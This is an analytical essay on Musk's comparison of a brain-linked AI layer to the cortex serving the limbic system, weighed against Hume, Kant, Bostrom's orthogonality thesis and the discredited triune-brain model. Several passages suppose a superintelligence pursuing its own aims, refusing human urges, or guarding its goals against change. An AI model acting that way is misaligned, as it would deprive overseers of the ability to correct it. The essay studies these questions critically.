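# The analogy between AI as a third brain layer and the cortex serving the limbic system

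## The claim that AI could serve us as the cortex serves the limbic system

The comparison of artificial intelligence (AI) to a third layer of the human brain is an argument about how people might live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink. The cortex handles language and planning, while a far simpler part of the brain, which Musk calls the limbic system, produces hunger, anger and lust. Musk says that the cortex, despite its greater intelligence, spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system. He argues that a digital layer vastly more intelligent than the cortex might continue to serve human drives in much the same way, if it were connected closely enough to the brain.

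Musk has made the argument in talks and interviews, and his wording changed a good deal between 2016 and 2024. In some versions he claims only that two very unequal systems can coexist without conflict in one head. In others he claims that the less intelligent system is in command, which is a much stronger claim and a more useful one if it is true.

### The parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It handles sight, hearing, touch, voluntary movement, language and planning. According to *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, blogger Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay on Musk's plans, the cortex is about two millimetres thick and would cover a square roughly 48 centimetres on a side if flattened. Its largest part is the neocortex, and popular writers often use the two words interchangeably. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, does much of the planning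 and self-restraint.

Anatomists call the structures beneath the cortex subcortical. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and swallowing. Above it sits the hypothalamus, which weighs about four grams. It monitors body temperature, the saltiness of the blood and stores of energy, and it produces hunger and thirst and triggers the release of hormones. The amygdala, a pair of almond-shaped clusters of neurons deep in the sides of the brain, responds to threats and helps give experiences their emotional weight. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in each hemisphere. They receive signals from nearly the whole cortex and help select which movement or habit goes ahead.

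"Limbic system" refers to brain structures that anatomists have linked to emotion and motivation. It usually includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus, the hippocampus (which the brain needs to form new memories) and the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere. Because the cingulate cortex is itself cortex, the two halves of Musk's comparison overlap a little. Lists vary, but they mostly exclude the brainstem and basal ganglia. Urban's description covers the amygdala, the hippocampus and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, but omits the hypothalamus, which most directly controls hunger and thirst. Musk uses the term even more loosely and seems to mean whatever in the brain produces urges.

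Musk calls the digital layer "tertiary". Urban's essay follows the neurologist Paul MacLean's model of the brain as three layers, with the brainstem at the bottom, which would make an AI the fourth. But Urban sets the brainstem aside because it works behind the scenes, so the limbic system becomes the primary layer, the cortex the secondary, and the AI the tertiary.

### The danger of an AI with aims of its own

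Musk offers the argument in reply to the fear that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, might dominate humanity as people dominate other animals if it had aims of its own. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and as Urban points out in Wait But Why, most of the harm they do to other species involves no hatred. The animals are in the way of something people want. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, a report on a television interview, Musk draws the parallel with other primates, which *Homo sapiens* pushed into small corners of the world once it became much smarter than they were. A milder possibility is that humans would live as pets. Musk told an audience in 2016, as ScienceAlert reported, that he did not love the idea of being a house cat, and a year later he told Urban that a house cat would be a good outcome.

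In Urban's essay, Musk also expressed this fear as a more technical question: if AIs are separate from people and vastly more intelligent, how could anyone ensure that their "optimization functions", the quantities they work to maximise, do not conflict with human interests? He proposed the digital layer as his answer, reasoning that an AI that was part of a person would be less likely to act against people than a separate one.

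Musk also feared that a dictator or a small group might monopolise powerful AI. Urban sorts Musk's projects by these two fears. OpenAI, the research company that Musk founded with Sam Altman and others in 2015, was meant to distribute the technology widely. The brain link was meant to deal with an AI that nobody could control. The categories overlap somewhat, because Musk also expected billions of people with AI extensions to act as checks on one another. Still, the two problems call for different remedies, since distributing AI widely does not by itself make each AI loyal. The comparison with the cortex concerns only loyalty.

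Neuralink, the company that is supposed to build the link, makes a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?* (Singer and Sagan, 2017) described it soon after its launch as a start-up whose implants would turn computers into a direct extension of the brain. Scientific American reported that at a public event in 2019 the company showed arrays of up to 3,072 flexible electrodes, which a surgical robot places in the cortex. By the summer of 2024 two people had implants, both with spinal cord damage. In an interview with the AI researcher Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Musk said that about 400 electrodes were giving signals in the second patient, and that the first had controlled a computer at twice the previous record speed with only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes working.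 The company's next product, Blindsight, is meant to give sight to blind people by stimulating the visual cortex. Musk calls the third layer a "long-term aspiration". The two patients' implants carry commands from a person to a machine and contain no superintelligence, so their success so far is evidence about electrodes and surgery, but very little evidence about whether a more intelligent layer would keep serving the person.

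### How Musk's claim changed

On 1 June 2016 Musk spoke at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event in California. Much of the press picked up his remark that people with phones and online accounts are already cyborgs, as in Business Insider India's *Elon Musk says humans are already cyborgs* (2016). In the same talk, quoted in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016), he imagined a digital layer above the cortex that would work "symbiotically" with the rest of a person, just as the cortex works with the limbic system. He did not rank the layers. In biology symbiosis means two species living in close association, and in everyday speech it suggests that both benefit, but neither meaning specifies whose aims the partnership pursues. Musk was not yet building the technology. He said somebody had to make a "neural lace", the novelist Iain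 M. Banks's term for a mesh that grows into the brain, and that if nobody else did, perhaps he should.

Musk gave a fuller version in September, in an interview with Sam Altman, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016). He said that the cortex and the limbic system sometimes disagree but "work together quite well", and that he had never found anyone who wished to be rid of either. He repeated that last observation in 2018 and 2019. It is decent evidence that a person can live contentedly with two very different systems, but it doesn't show which system governs. From this limited evidence, Musk concluded that merging with AI would "solve the control problem", the problem of keeping a very capable AI acting as people intend, provided that anyone who wanted the merger could have it. He said there would be no AI dictator to fear because "we are the AI, collectively". He added that he was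 not advocating this future, only naming the best of the alternatives he could think of.

The exact comparison first appears in this series in Urban's 2017 essay. Musk told him that, with tight enough integration, the AI would be "you" rather than something other, and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The analogy implies that whatever holds between the cortex and the limbic system should also hold between the AI and the cortex.

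Urban spends most of his effort on what the word "you" would cover. He observes that people who need food say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", although the hunger starts in that part of the brain without their choosing it. In the same way, a person whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it", and disagreeing with the AI about strategy would feel like thinking something over. Urban admits that he could hold on to this idea only for moments at a time before he went back to picturing the AI as a voice in his head, an outside system that he was talking to. He also asked Musk whether an interface would be enough, given how much faster computers run than brains. Musk replied guardedly that it would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

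Urban's own material raises two difficulties. First, something can feel like part of oneself and still work against what one wants. His standard example is procrastination, where the urge to put work off feels as much like "me" as the wish to get it done. An AI that felt like "me" could be at odds with its owner in the same way. Second, Musk's hope requires the cortex to serve the limbic system, but Urban calls the prefrontal cortex the adult in the head and suspects that gaining control over the limbic system is both what maturity means and the core human struggle. If that relationship repeats one level up, the AI becomes the adult and the human cortex becomes the part that needs managing.

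On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, Musk said that people may believe the thinking part of them is in charge, but the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system" and uses most of its computing power to keep that system happy. The quotation comes from the transcript at The Singju Post, and a separate set of quotations from the interview at organism.earth has the same wording. In 2016 he had described the two as partners, but now he described the more intelligent one as serving the other. He said the outcome with AI could be good if the connection between the cortex and its AI extension carried enough information that the AI did not "de facto separate". Billions of people might then have such extensions, and humanity's future would be the sum of what they all wanted.

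Musk was much gloomier elsewhere in the same conversation, telling Rogan that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control" and that his years of urging governments to regulate it had been futile. He presented the merger as probably the best scenario for people, since they could join AI if they could not beat it. He also said that the AI growing up around social networks was largely a projection of primal drives, and that these services succeed according to how much "limbic resonance" they achieve. So he already had an example of digital systems that cater to the limbic system, and it was not entirely positive.

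The argument is most explicit in the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *Elon Musk*. Musk said there that a human being is like a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it, and that the monkey brain does the steering. In his words, "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", although one would expect the reverse. He said the limbic system does not understand what the cortex is doing; it is just hungry, tired or angry, and passes the impulse on. His favourite example was sex, which people spend an enormous amount of thought on even with procreation "not even being a factor".

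Part of the fear of superintelligence is that the more intelligent party will take control. If the cortex serves the less intelligent limbic system in every human, then intelligence does not always bring control, and Musk concluded that there was "room for optimism". But he went on to hope only that the digital layer might "coexist peacefully" with the cortex and limbic system, which is weaker than his premise because it doesn't imply that the layer would serve them. He put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with AI at "above zero percent" and joked that it might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand and beyond as the company improved.

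Listeners could easily miss the reversal. Inverse summed up the same interview by reporting that the cortex "tries to control the limbic system", which is closer to Urban's adult in the head than to anything Musk had said. The mistake is understandable because most people think of willpower that way. But the comparison is comforting only if the cortex serves the limbic system, and that description of the brain is contested.

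In 2024, Fridman asked what use humans would be to a superintelligent species, and Musk answered that there was "some argument for humans as a source of will". In his account, desires start in the limbic system and pass through the cortex to phones and laptops. His example was dating apps, which already put gigawatts of computing into pursuing partners, something that also occupies much of the cortex. He suggested that an AI "in a benign scenario" might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

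In earlier versions of the analogy, Musk was explaining why an AI might remain on people's side. In this one, he proposed that people could give the AI a reason to do anything at all. That would put humans in a strong position if a superintelligence had no aims until someone gave it some. But his original fear was of an AI that does have aims, and such an AI would not need people to supply a will. By using the word "benign", he sets that case aside without arguing against it. The new version also requires less of the hardware, because a phone already counts as a tertiary layer and the implant is meant to widen the connection.

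Fridman objected that human will is more than limbic. He gave the desire for power as an example, and Musk replied that this was probably limbic too. When Fridman added that people also want to relieve suffering in the world, Musk agreed that some do, though not everybody. Musk then volunteered that some goals are "fairly cerebral", including his own wish to understand the universe, which he hoped AI would share. Later in the interview, he said that people keep too many parts in a design because they remember with pain the one time they removed a part that turned out to be needed. He therefore tells his engineering teams to delete so much that they have to put at least a tenth of it back, and he called this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". The example fits poorly with the claim that the cortex serves the limbic system, because here the cortex overrules it as a matter of policy.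 Musk also said he would not want to claim that the whole scheme was a panacea.

Musk has since sounded more pessimistic at least once. Futurism reported that in August 2025 he posted that AI was obviously going to "one-shot the human limbic system". "One-shot" is gaming slang for beating an opponent with a single blow, so the post does not suggest that the limbic system would stay in charge.

### Kurzweil's extended neocortex

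Before Musk, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described a similar digital extension on top of the brain in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Kurzweil describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognisers, small circuits that each learn to detect one kind of pattern, from simple shapes at the bottom to abstract ideas at the top. He suggests that computers in the cloud could add more recognisers than the skull has room for, and that a person would think with the biological and synthetic ones together.

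Kurzweil also thinks that much of the human drive to seek gratification and avoid danger still comes from what he calls the old brain, the parts that predate the mammals. The neocortex works out how to act on those motives and modulates them, so an ancient urge for conquest or sex may be expressed as a poem or a business. This resembles Musk's picture, but gives the neocortex more influence over what the motives become.

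The larger difference is that Kurzweil would add more neocortex, built on the same plan and doing the same job, while Musk would add a third layer, a digital superintelligence with its own design. In Kurzweil's case, whatever ties the present neocortex to the old brain would only have to extend to a bigger neocortex. Musk's proposal needs a new relationship to form between the superintelligence and the cortex, similar to the one that already exists between the cortex and the limbic system.

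In the Rogan interview, Musk said that people would probably choose to keep their biological selves, and Rogan raised the alternative of a "Ray Kurzweil scenario" in which they download themselves into a computer. Musk thought such copies would be possible as a backup if the body died. But his argument depends on people keeping the biological original, or at least a faithful copy of its drives, because without a limbic system the upper layers would have nothing to serve.

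## The argument in steps and what "serving" means

Musk has never set his argument out in order, but the things he has said in different interviews fit into five steps.

1. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system.
2. The cortex nevertheless serves the limbic system.
3. So a gap in intelligence does not by itself prevent the more intelligent system from serving the less intelligent one.
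4. A digital layer would stand to the brain as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
5. So the digital layer would serve human drives, the states such as hunger and thirst that make people seek some things and avoid others.

Steps 3 and 5 are both conclusions, but step 3 is much more modest because a single real case is enough to prove it. If steps 1 and 2 are true, the human brain is a counterexample to the claim that a far more intelligent system will never serve a less intelligent one. It doesn't matter how the cortex came to serve, or whether engineers could ever copy the arrangement. A parent who gets up at night to feed a newborn would also be a counterexample, so step 3 would probably hold even if neuroscientists rejected Musk's account of the cortex. But a much wider gap in intelligence, or something else about a superintelligence, might still prevent service.

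Step 5 is a prediction about a machine that nobody has built, and one real case is not enough to support it. The digital layer would serve for the same reason as the cortex only if whatever makes the cortex serve were also present between the layer and the brain. If, for example, chemical signals from the hypothalamus keep the cortex working on finding food, a digital layer that those signals never reached would lack that reason to serve, even if it sat directly above the cortex in diagrams.

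### What makes an argument by analogy strong

An argument by analogy uses a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. Musk's source is the cortex and the limbic system, and his target is the digital layer and the brain. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Musk's analogy therefore requires the relation between the layers to be the same in both cases, but it doesn't require microchips to resemble neurons.

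Counting similarities is a poor way to test whether an analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. According to the entry, no one has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inferences.

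In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing the two cases in an analogy in parallel columns. She called the similarities across the columns horizontal relations and the connections within each column vertical relations. She required the vertical relations to be causal, and the cases to have some observable similarity and no known difference in their causally relevant properties. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and by Hesse's standard that analogy failed when they discovered that heat is not conserved. Her conditions may be a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points.

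In his 2010 account, Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, starts with the source, where there must be a clear link between the known similarities and the feature one hopes to carry over. There must also be reason to think that the same link could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge that guess, Bartha would check whether the proof about rectangles relies on anything that is missing in three dimensions.

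In Hesse's columns, Musk's argument looks roughly like this:

| Cortex and limbic system | Digital layer and brain |
|---|---|
| The cortex is far more intelligent | The layer would be far more intelligent |
| Nerve fibres carry signals both ways | Electrodes would carry signals both ways |
| Both grew together in one body | Engineers would build the layer and attach it |
| Something causes the cortex to serve | Unknown |
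| The cortex serves the limbic system | The layer would serve human drives (inferred) |

Musk stresses the gap in intelligence more than any other similarity, but that gap cannot be why the cortex serves the limbic system. If the cortex does serve, it does so despite being more intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in an argument about Mars. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Both places are cold, which makes them more alike but also makes life less likely. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was a better place to expect microbes then, even though it was less like Antarctica. A large gap in intelligence may likewise strengthen the resemblance between AI and the cortex while making it less likely that AI would serve people.

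Step 4 then rests only on the physical connection and whatever it carries. Musk insists that the link should carry a lot of information, which suggests that he recognizes this, but a link could carry any amount of information without making the AI layer loyal.

An analogy can also support a weak conclusion without supporting a strong one. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought this was "not unplausible", since Reid had claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets that the important properties might all have been among the unknown ones. Both reactions fit Musk's argument. The analogy gives some support to his cautious remark that the layers might "coexist peacefully",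 and perhaps justifies looking into the idea. The claim that the AI layer would serve human drives needs far more support, and nobody has a superintelligent layer to examine.

### Four senses of "serve"

"Serve" has at least four meanings that bear on the argument. In each, A is the system being served and B is the system serving it.

- Aims: A sets B's final aims, which are the things B pursues for their own sake and not as a step towards something else.
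- Training: A's signals train B, so that B does more of what the signals reward and less of what they punish.
- Command: A can order B to act, or stop it.
- Benefit: B's work benefits A.

Musk's wording shifts between these senses. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he said that the cortex is "constantly trying to make the monkey brain happy", which sounds like the limbic system benefits. Later in the interview, he said that an impulse "tells the cortex to go satisfy that", which could mean either that the impulse commands the cortex or that it sets the cortex's aim.

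Suppose a woman gets hungry at six in the evening and starts to plan dinner. Her hypothalamus has detected that her energy stores are low, and eating becomes her aim. Her cortex plans how to get a meal, taking into account that she has eggs but no bread and that the shop shuts at seven. Buying bread is only a means, so she would skip it if she found a loaf in the freezer. The meal tastes good and leaves her full, and those signals train her to plan the same dish again next week. If one of the eggs is rotten, she gags and spits it out before she can think, so a reflex can override her plan. The food benefits her whole body, including the hypothalamus, which also needs fuel.

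On an evening like that, all four kinds of service happen together and are easy to mistake for one. On other evenings, only some of them occur. She may have eaten already and be cooking for friends, using skills she learned over years of making dinner when hungry, although none of tonight's aims come from hunger. She may be ill and have no appetite, but make soup because her doctor told her to, so her body benefits from a meal that hunger had no part in. She may be very hungry and eat bad shellfish, so the aim comes from hunger but the meal harms her. Or she may be hungry and decide to finish a report first. Hunger keeps bringing dinner to mind, but it cannot force her to go to the kitchen in the way that the gag reflex can empty her mouth.

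Benefit is the weakest kind of service, partly because it is mutual. The hypothalamus helps keep the body in a state the cortex can survive, so by this standard the limbic system serves the cortex too. One party can also benefit another while dominating it completely. To use Musk's comparison, the owner of a house cat makes it better off by feeding it and paying the vet, but also decides where it lives and whether it has kittens.

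His conclusion is reassuring mainly if "serve" refers to aims. A digital layer would be subordinate to people if it took its final aims from them and kept doing so even when it could do otherwise. If "serve" refers to command, the conclusion offers some reassurance, but only while the layer cannot evade orders, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at evading them.

The argument must also use "serve" in the same sense from step 2 to step 5. To justify the hope that a digital layer would take its final aims from people, it has to establish that the cortex takes its final aims from the limbic system. Showing that the cortex serves in the sense of benefit is easy, since the food it helps obtain nourishes the hypothalamus. Evidence that rewards shape the cortex's habits would show that it serves in the sense of training, but neither fact would establish that its final aims come from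 the limbic system.

### Whether reason can supply aims of its own

The idea of a clever servant with a simpler master has a famous precedent in the philosophy of David Hume. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind.

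Hume divided reasoning into two kinds, working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovering causes and effects. He argued that neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and without some such wish he would have no use for the total. Knowing that one thing causes another also won't move you if you care about neither. Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only an opposing impulse can do that, and reason cannot produce one. He also argued that a passion does not represent anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot be false in the way a belief can. He therefore concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

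Reason can still change what people want by correcting their beliefs. Hume gives the example of longing for a fruit until someone convinces him that it does not taste good. If the woman planning dinner wanted to go to a particular restaurant and learned that it had closed, she would stop wanting to go there, but she would be just as hungry.

When she turns down a second helping for the sake of her health, Hume's explanation is that one passion has overcome another. Love of life is what he calls a calm passion, and calm passions disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. That is why it feels as though reason has overruled appetite. He also counts benevolence, resentment and kindness to children as calm passions. His passions therefore include much more than hunger, anger and lust, and he does not say where in the brain they arise. If he is right, reasoning gets its final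 aims from something else, but that need not be the limbic system. Some of those aims might even arise in the cortex, which does many things besides reasoning.

Immanuel Kant held that reason can supply an aim by itself. Suppose the woman has promised to save the last portion for a flatmate who is working late, and is tempted to eat it. Kant's test is whether she could will that everyone act on the principle of breaking a promise whenever they are hungry. If she could not, she must leave the food alone. Kant thought seeing this could move her to do so even if she had no wish to be kind.

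Kant and Hume may disagree less than they seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, Kant accepted that feeling plays some part when reason moves a person to act. He called this feeling respect for the moral law and believed that reason produces it. Scholars disagree about whether respect causes the action or is only an effect of being moved by reason. If it is the cause, Kant agreed with Hume that reason never moves people without the help of a feeling, and they differed over whether reason can create that feeling. Kant also doubted whether anyone had ever acted from duty alone, so his theory is poor evidence that people often do.

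Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986) that Hume's case depends on a hidden assumption. His conclusion that pure reason never moves anyone follows only if pure reason gives no guidance about what to do. If it does give guidance, Hume's argument cannot show that rational people are unable to act on it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard goes further and argues that even the rule that people should take the means to their ends cannot stand alone. Unless some principle requires the woman to adopt dinner as an end, no principle requires her to go out for bread. Hume's followers could reply that she goes out because she is hungry, whether or not anything requires it. Whether the standards of reason apply to people's ends or only to their choice of means is still one of the large issues in the field, according to the Stanford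 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*.

If Kant and Korsgaard are right, some human aims begin with reasoning, and the cortex does not take all its final aims from the limbic system. A superintelligent layer that reasoned better than people do might likewise arrive at aims that no human drive had given it. Those aims might be admirable, and the machine might be safe to live with. But it would be acting on its own judgement, and it could refuse to satisfy an urge it considered wrong. A rationalist therefore has some reason to hope that a superintelligence would be good, but that is also a reason to doubt that it would be a servant.

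### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a claim about artificial minds that is close to Hume's. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

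The thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs can move an agent without any desire, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

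The orthogonality thesis supports step 3. A superintelligence could in principle have the final goal of keeping a particular person fed, safe and content, so a gap in intelligence does not rule out service. But the thesis equally allows a superintelligence to have the goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings might not be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power.

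Some writers have treated the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which a modest claim about what is theoretically possible makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments warrant. Going straight from step 3 to step 5 is the same mistake in the optimistic direction.

Bostrom suggests predicting a system's goals from what its designers managed to build into it, what it inherited if they copied it from a human mind, and what it would find useful whatever its final goal was. Musk's digital layer would not be a copy of anyone's mind, and things that are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence, would be just as useful to a layer that did not serve people. His case for its loyalty therefore has to rest on design, including the design of the link to the brain.

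Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at finding means to ends, but doubt it for human-like general intelligence. A person who grew up caring only about paperclips could think about that goal and give it up, and Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from doing the same. They were criticizing the argument that AI threatens human survival, but their point is also a problem for Musk, because a layer that could reconsider its goals could reconsider serving. Bostrom's partial answer is that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He suggests that people may often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

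In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to continue text plausibly by training on human writing, and he thinks they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing. A model designing a paperclip factory will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step, except perhaps commentary on Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Heylighen adds that language models take their goals from the user's prompt and have no drives of their own.

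Heylighen probably makes the training text sound more wholesome than it is, since novels, histories and court reports are full of murder and fraud. He is also describing only one kind of machine, so he doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about possible machines. Still, step 5 needs this kind of evidence about how real AI systems acquire their aims. If Heylighen is right, people would have some reason to expect a digital layer built from a language model to respect human values, but that reason would come from the text the model learned from, not from the way the cortex treats the limbic system.

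## Whether the brain evolved in layers

Specialists in brain evolution have long rejected the three-layer model of the brain that Urban took from Paul MacLean. Musk comes close to this model when he describes a person as a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it. MacLean, who developed the model from 1949 onwards, called the human brain "triune", or three in one, because he believed that evolution had built it in three stages, adding each new layer on top of the earlier ones and leaving those in place. If MacLean had been right, evolution would already have twice added a new layer to an existing brain, which is what Musk wants to do with electronics.

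### MacLean's three brains

| MacLean's name | Main structures | When he thought it arose | What he thought it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia, parts of the brainstem | In reptiles | Daily routines, territory, displays of threat and courtship |
| Old mammalian | Limbic system | In early mammals | Emotion, feeding, sex, care of the young |
| New mammalian | Neocortex | In later mammals, above all humans | Language, planning, problem solving |

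MacLean studied the limbic system first, although he came to believe it was the second of the brain's three parts to evolve. According to Pogliano's *Lucky Triune Brain*, a history based on MacLean's private papers, he began in the late 1940s by recording the brain activity of epileptic patients with electrodes slid through their nostrils to the base of the brain. He had read a 1937 paper in which the anatomist James Papez proposed that a group of connected structures, including the hypothalamus, the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, produced emotion. In 1949 MacLean argued that this crude old "visceral brain" still dominated people's emotional behaviour, while the newest part of the brain handled intellectual work. He renamed the visceral brain the limbic system in 1952.

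For about ten years MacLean wrote of only two brains, an old one and a new one. He added the reptilian brain in 1959, and by 1965 he was comparing the nervous system to a house that gains wings and upper floors over time. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, he recalls that press reports of his 1969 lectures in Canada made it sound as though three separate brains directed each person. He then chose the word "triune" to suggest three parts that mesh together and are only somewhat independent. But he also described them as three biological computers, each with its own intelligence, subjectivity and memory, so readers could understandably take him to mean three minds in one head.

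MacLean did many experiments, including some on the reptilian part with Neil Greenberg. They used green anole lizards, which make a challenge display when they see a rival. Each of a lizard's eyes sends its signals almost entirely to the opposite side of the brain, so they could damage one side, cover one eye at a time, and compare the two sides in the same animal. Only lizards with damage to the basal ganglia failed to display, and only when they saw the rival through the eye connected to the damaged side. MacLean found something similar in a variety of squirrel monkey that greets its own reflection with calls, spread thighs and an erection. In tests on 105 monkeys, the display appeared 82 percent of the time, and damage to one part of the basal ganglia could eliminate it.

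MacLean's main evidence about the limbic system came from epilepsy. Seizures that start in limbic structures often begin with a sudden feeling, such as fear, joy, hunger or thirst, that nothing in the patient's surroundings explains. He and Michael Murphy also removed the entire neocortex from newborn hamsters. The animals grew up normally and showed every kind of typical hamster behaviour. When they destroyed the cingulate cortex as well, the hamsters never played, and the mothers cared less well for their young. In squirrel monkeys, removing a strip of cingulate cortex permanently ended the cries they make when alone. MacLean thought that nursing, calling to keep mother and young together, and play were the behaviours that most clearly set mammals apart from other vertebrates. He therefore linked the history of the limbic system to the history of mammals.

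These experiments are good evidence of what the structures do in living animals, but little evidence of when the structures appeared. The hamsters could feed, mate and raise young without a neocortex, and the result would have been the same if the neocortex had been the oldest part of the brain. To work out when each structure appeared, MacLean had to compare living species, and the anatomical knowledge available to him was poor. In the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* (2012), biologists wrongly believed that basal ganglia made up most of the forebrain in reptiles and birds.

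### Koestler, Sagan and the unruly animal

The novelist Arthur Koestler and the astronomer Carl Sagan did much to make the theory famous. Koestler gave it a chapter in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), and Sagan did the same in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Sagan had heard MacLean lecture in 1971 and wrote to him that the three brains reminded him of Freud's id, ego and superego, and of Plato's image of a charioteer with two horses. By 1990 John Durant, a professor of the public understanding of science, thought the triune brain was probably the most influential idea in postwar brain science, at least among the public.

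None of these men thought the layers worked well together. Pogliano quotes MacLean's joke that so many people see a psychiatrist to find out why the horse within them keeps throwing them. Koestler argued that the human brain had grown too fast for evolution to connect its old and new parts well enough, and he blamed this for a streak of insanity in human history. Sagan told MacLean that while preparing a lecture on freedom, he had found freedom's enemy in the reptilian part of the brain.

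MacLean sometimes sounded like Musk, as in 1979, when he told a reporter from *Science* that people's rational perceptions of truth were merely the cortex rationalising feelings that welled up from the limbic system. But he was upset when listeners concluded that mute, preprogrammed forces entirely governed human behaviour, and he hoped that the prefrontal cortex would teach people to tame their emotions. So even if the triune brain theory is accepted in full, its promoters don't provide a precedent for a new layer peacefully serving the older ones. If Koestler was right, the last powerful new layer arrived quickly and with bad results, which is a reason to be nervous about adding another.

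### The case against stacking

The best-known recent criticism of the theory is by Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. They reject the beliefs that newer brain structures were added over older ones as vertebrates evolved, and that the newer structures gave animals newer and more complex abilities, including language. They write that neurobiologists discredited this picture long ago and that researchers who study nervous system evolution unanimously reject it, but that psychologists still teach it.

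They sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* quotes a passage from their paper reporting that 14 of the books mention brain evolution and that 86 percent of those contain at least one error of this kind. That is 12 books, or 60 percent of the sample. Only two gave an account that specialists would accept.

The idea of a ladder from fish through reptiles to humans is part of the problem, because mammals did not descend from lizards. The two groups share an ancestor that lived around 320 million years ago, and lizard brains have kept evolving since then, as ours have. MacLean knew this and wrote that no living reptile stands in the direct line of mammals. He chose lizards because an early relative of the mammals had a similar skeleton, but a modern lizard is still a doubtful guide to the shared ancestor's brain.

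The layered account also misdescribes how evolution changes a brain. In *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) argue that vertebrates share the same basic brain regions and differ mostly in how large each region is. They compare brain evolution to that of the elephant's trunk, which is a snout with very different proportions, not a new organ on top of one.

The dates also fit MacLean's stages badly. Scientific American points out that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, so the "reptilian" part is much older than reptiles. The earliest mammals already had a well-formed neocortex. This second fact weakens Musk's comparison the most, because it means there was no stage at which mammals had a limbic system but no neocortex.

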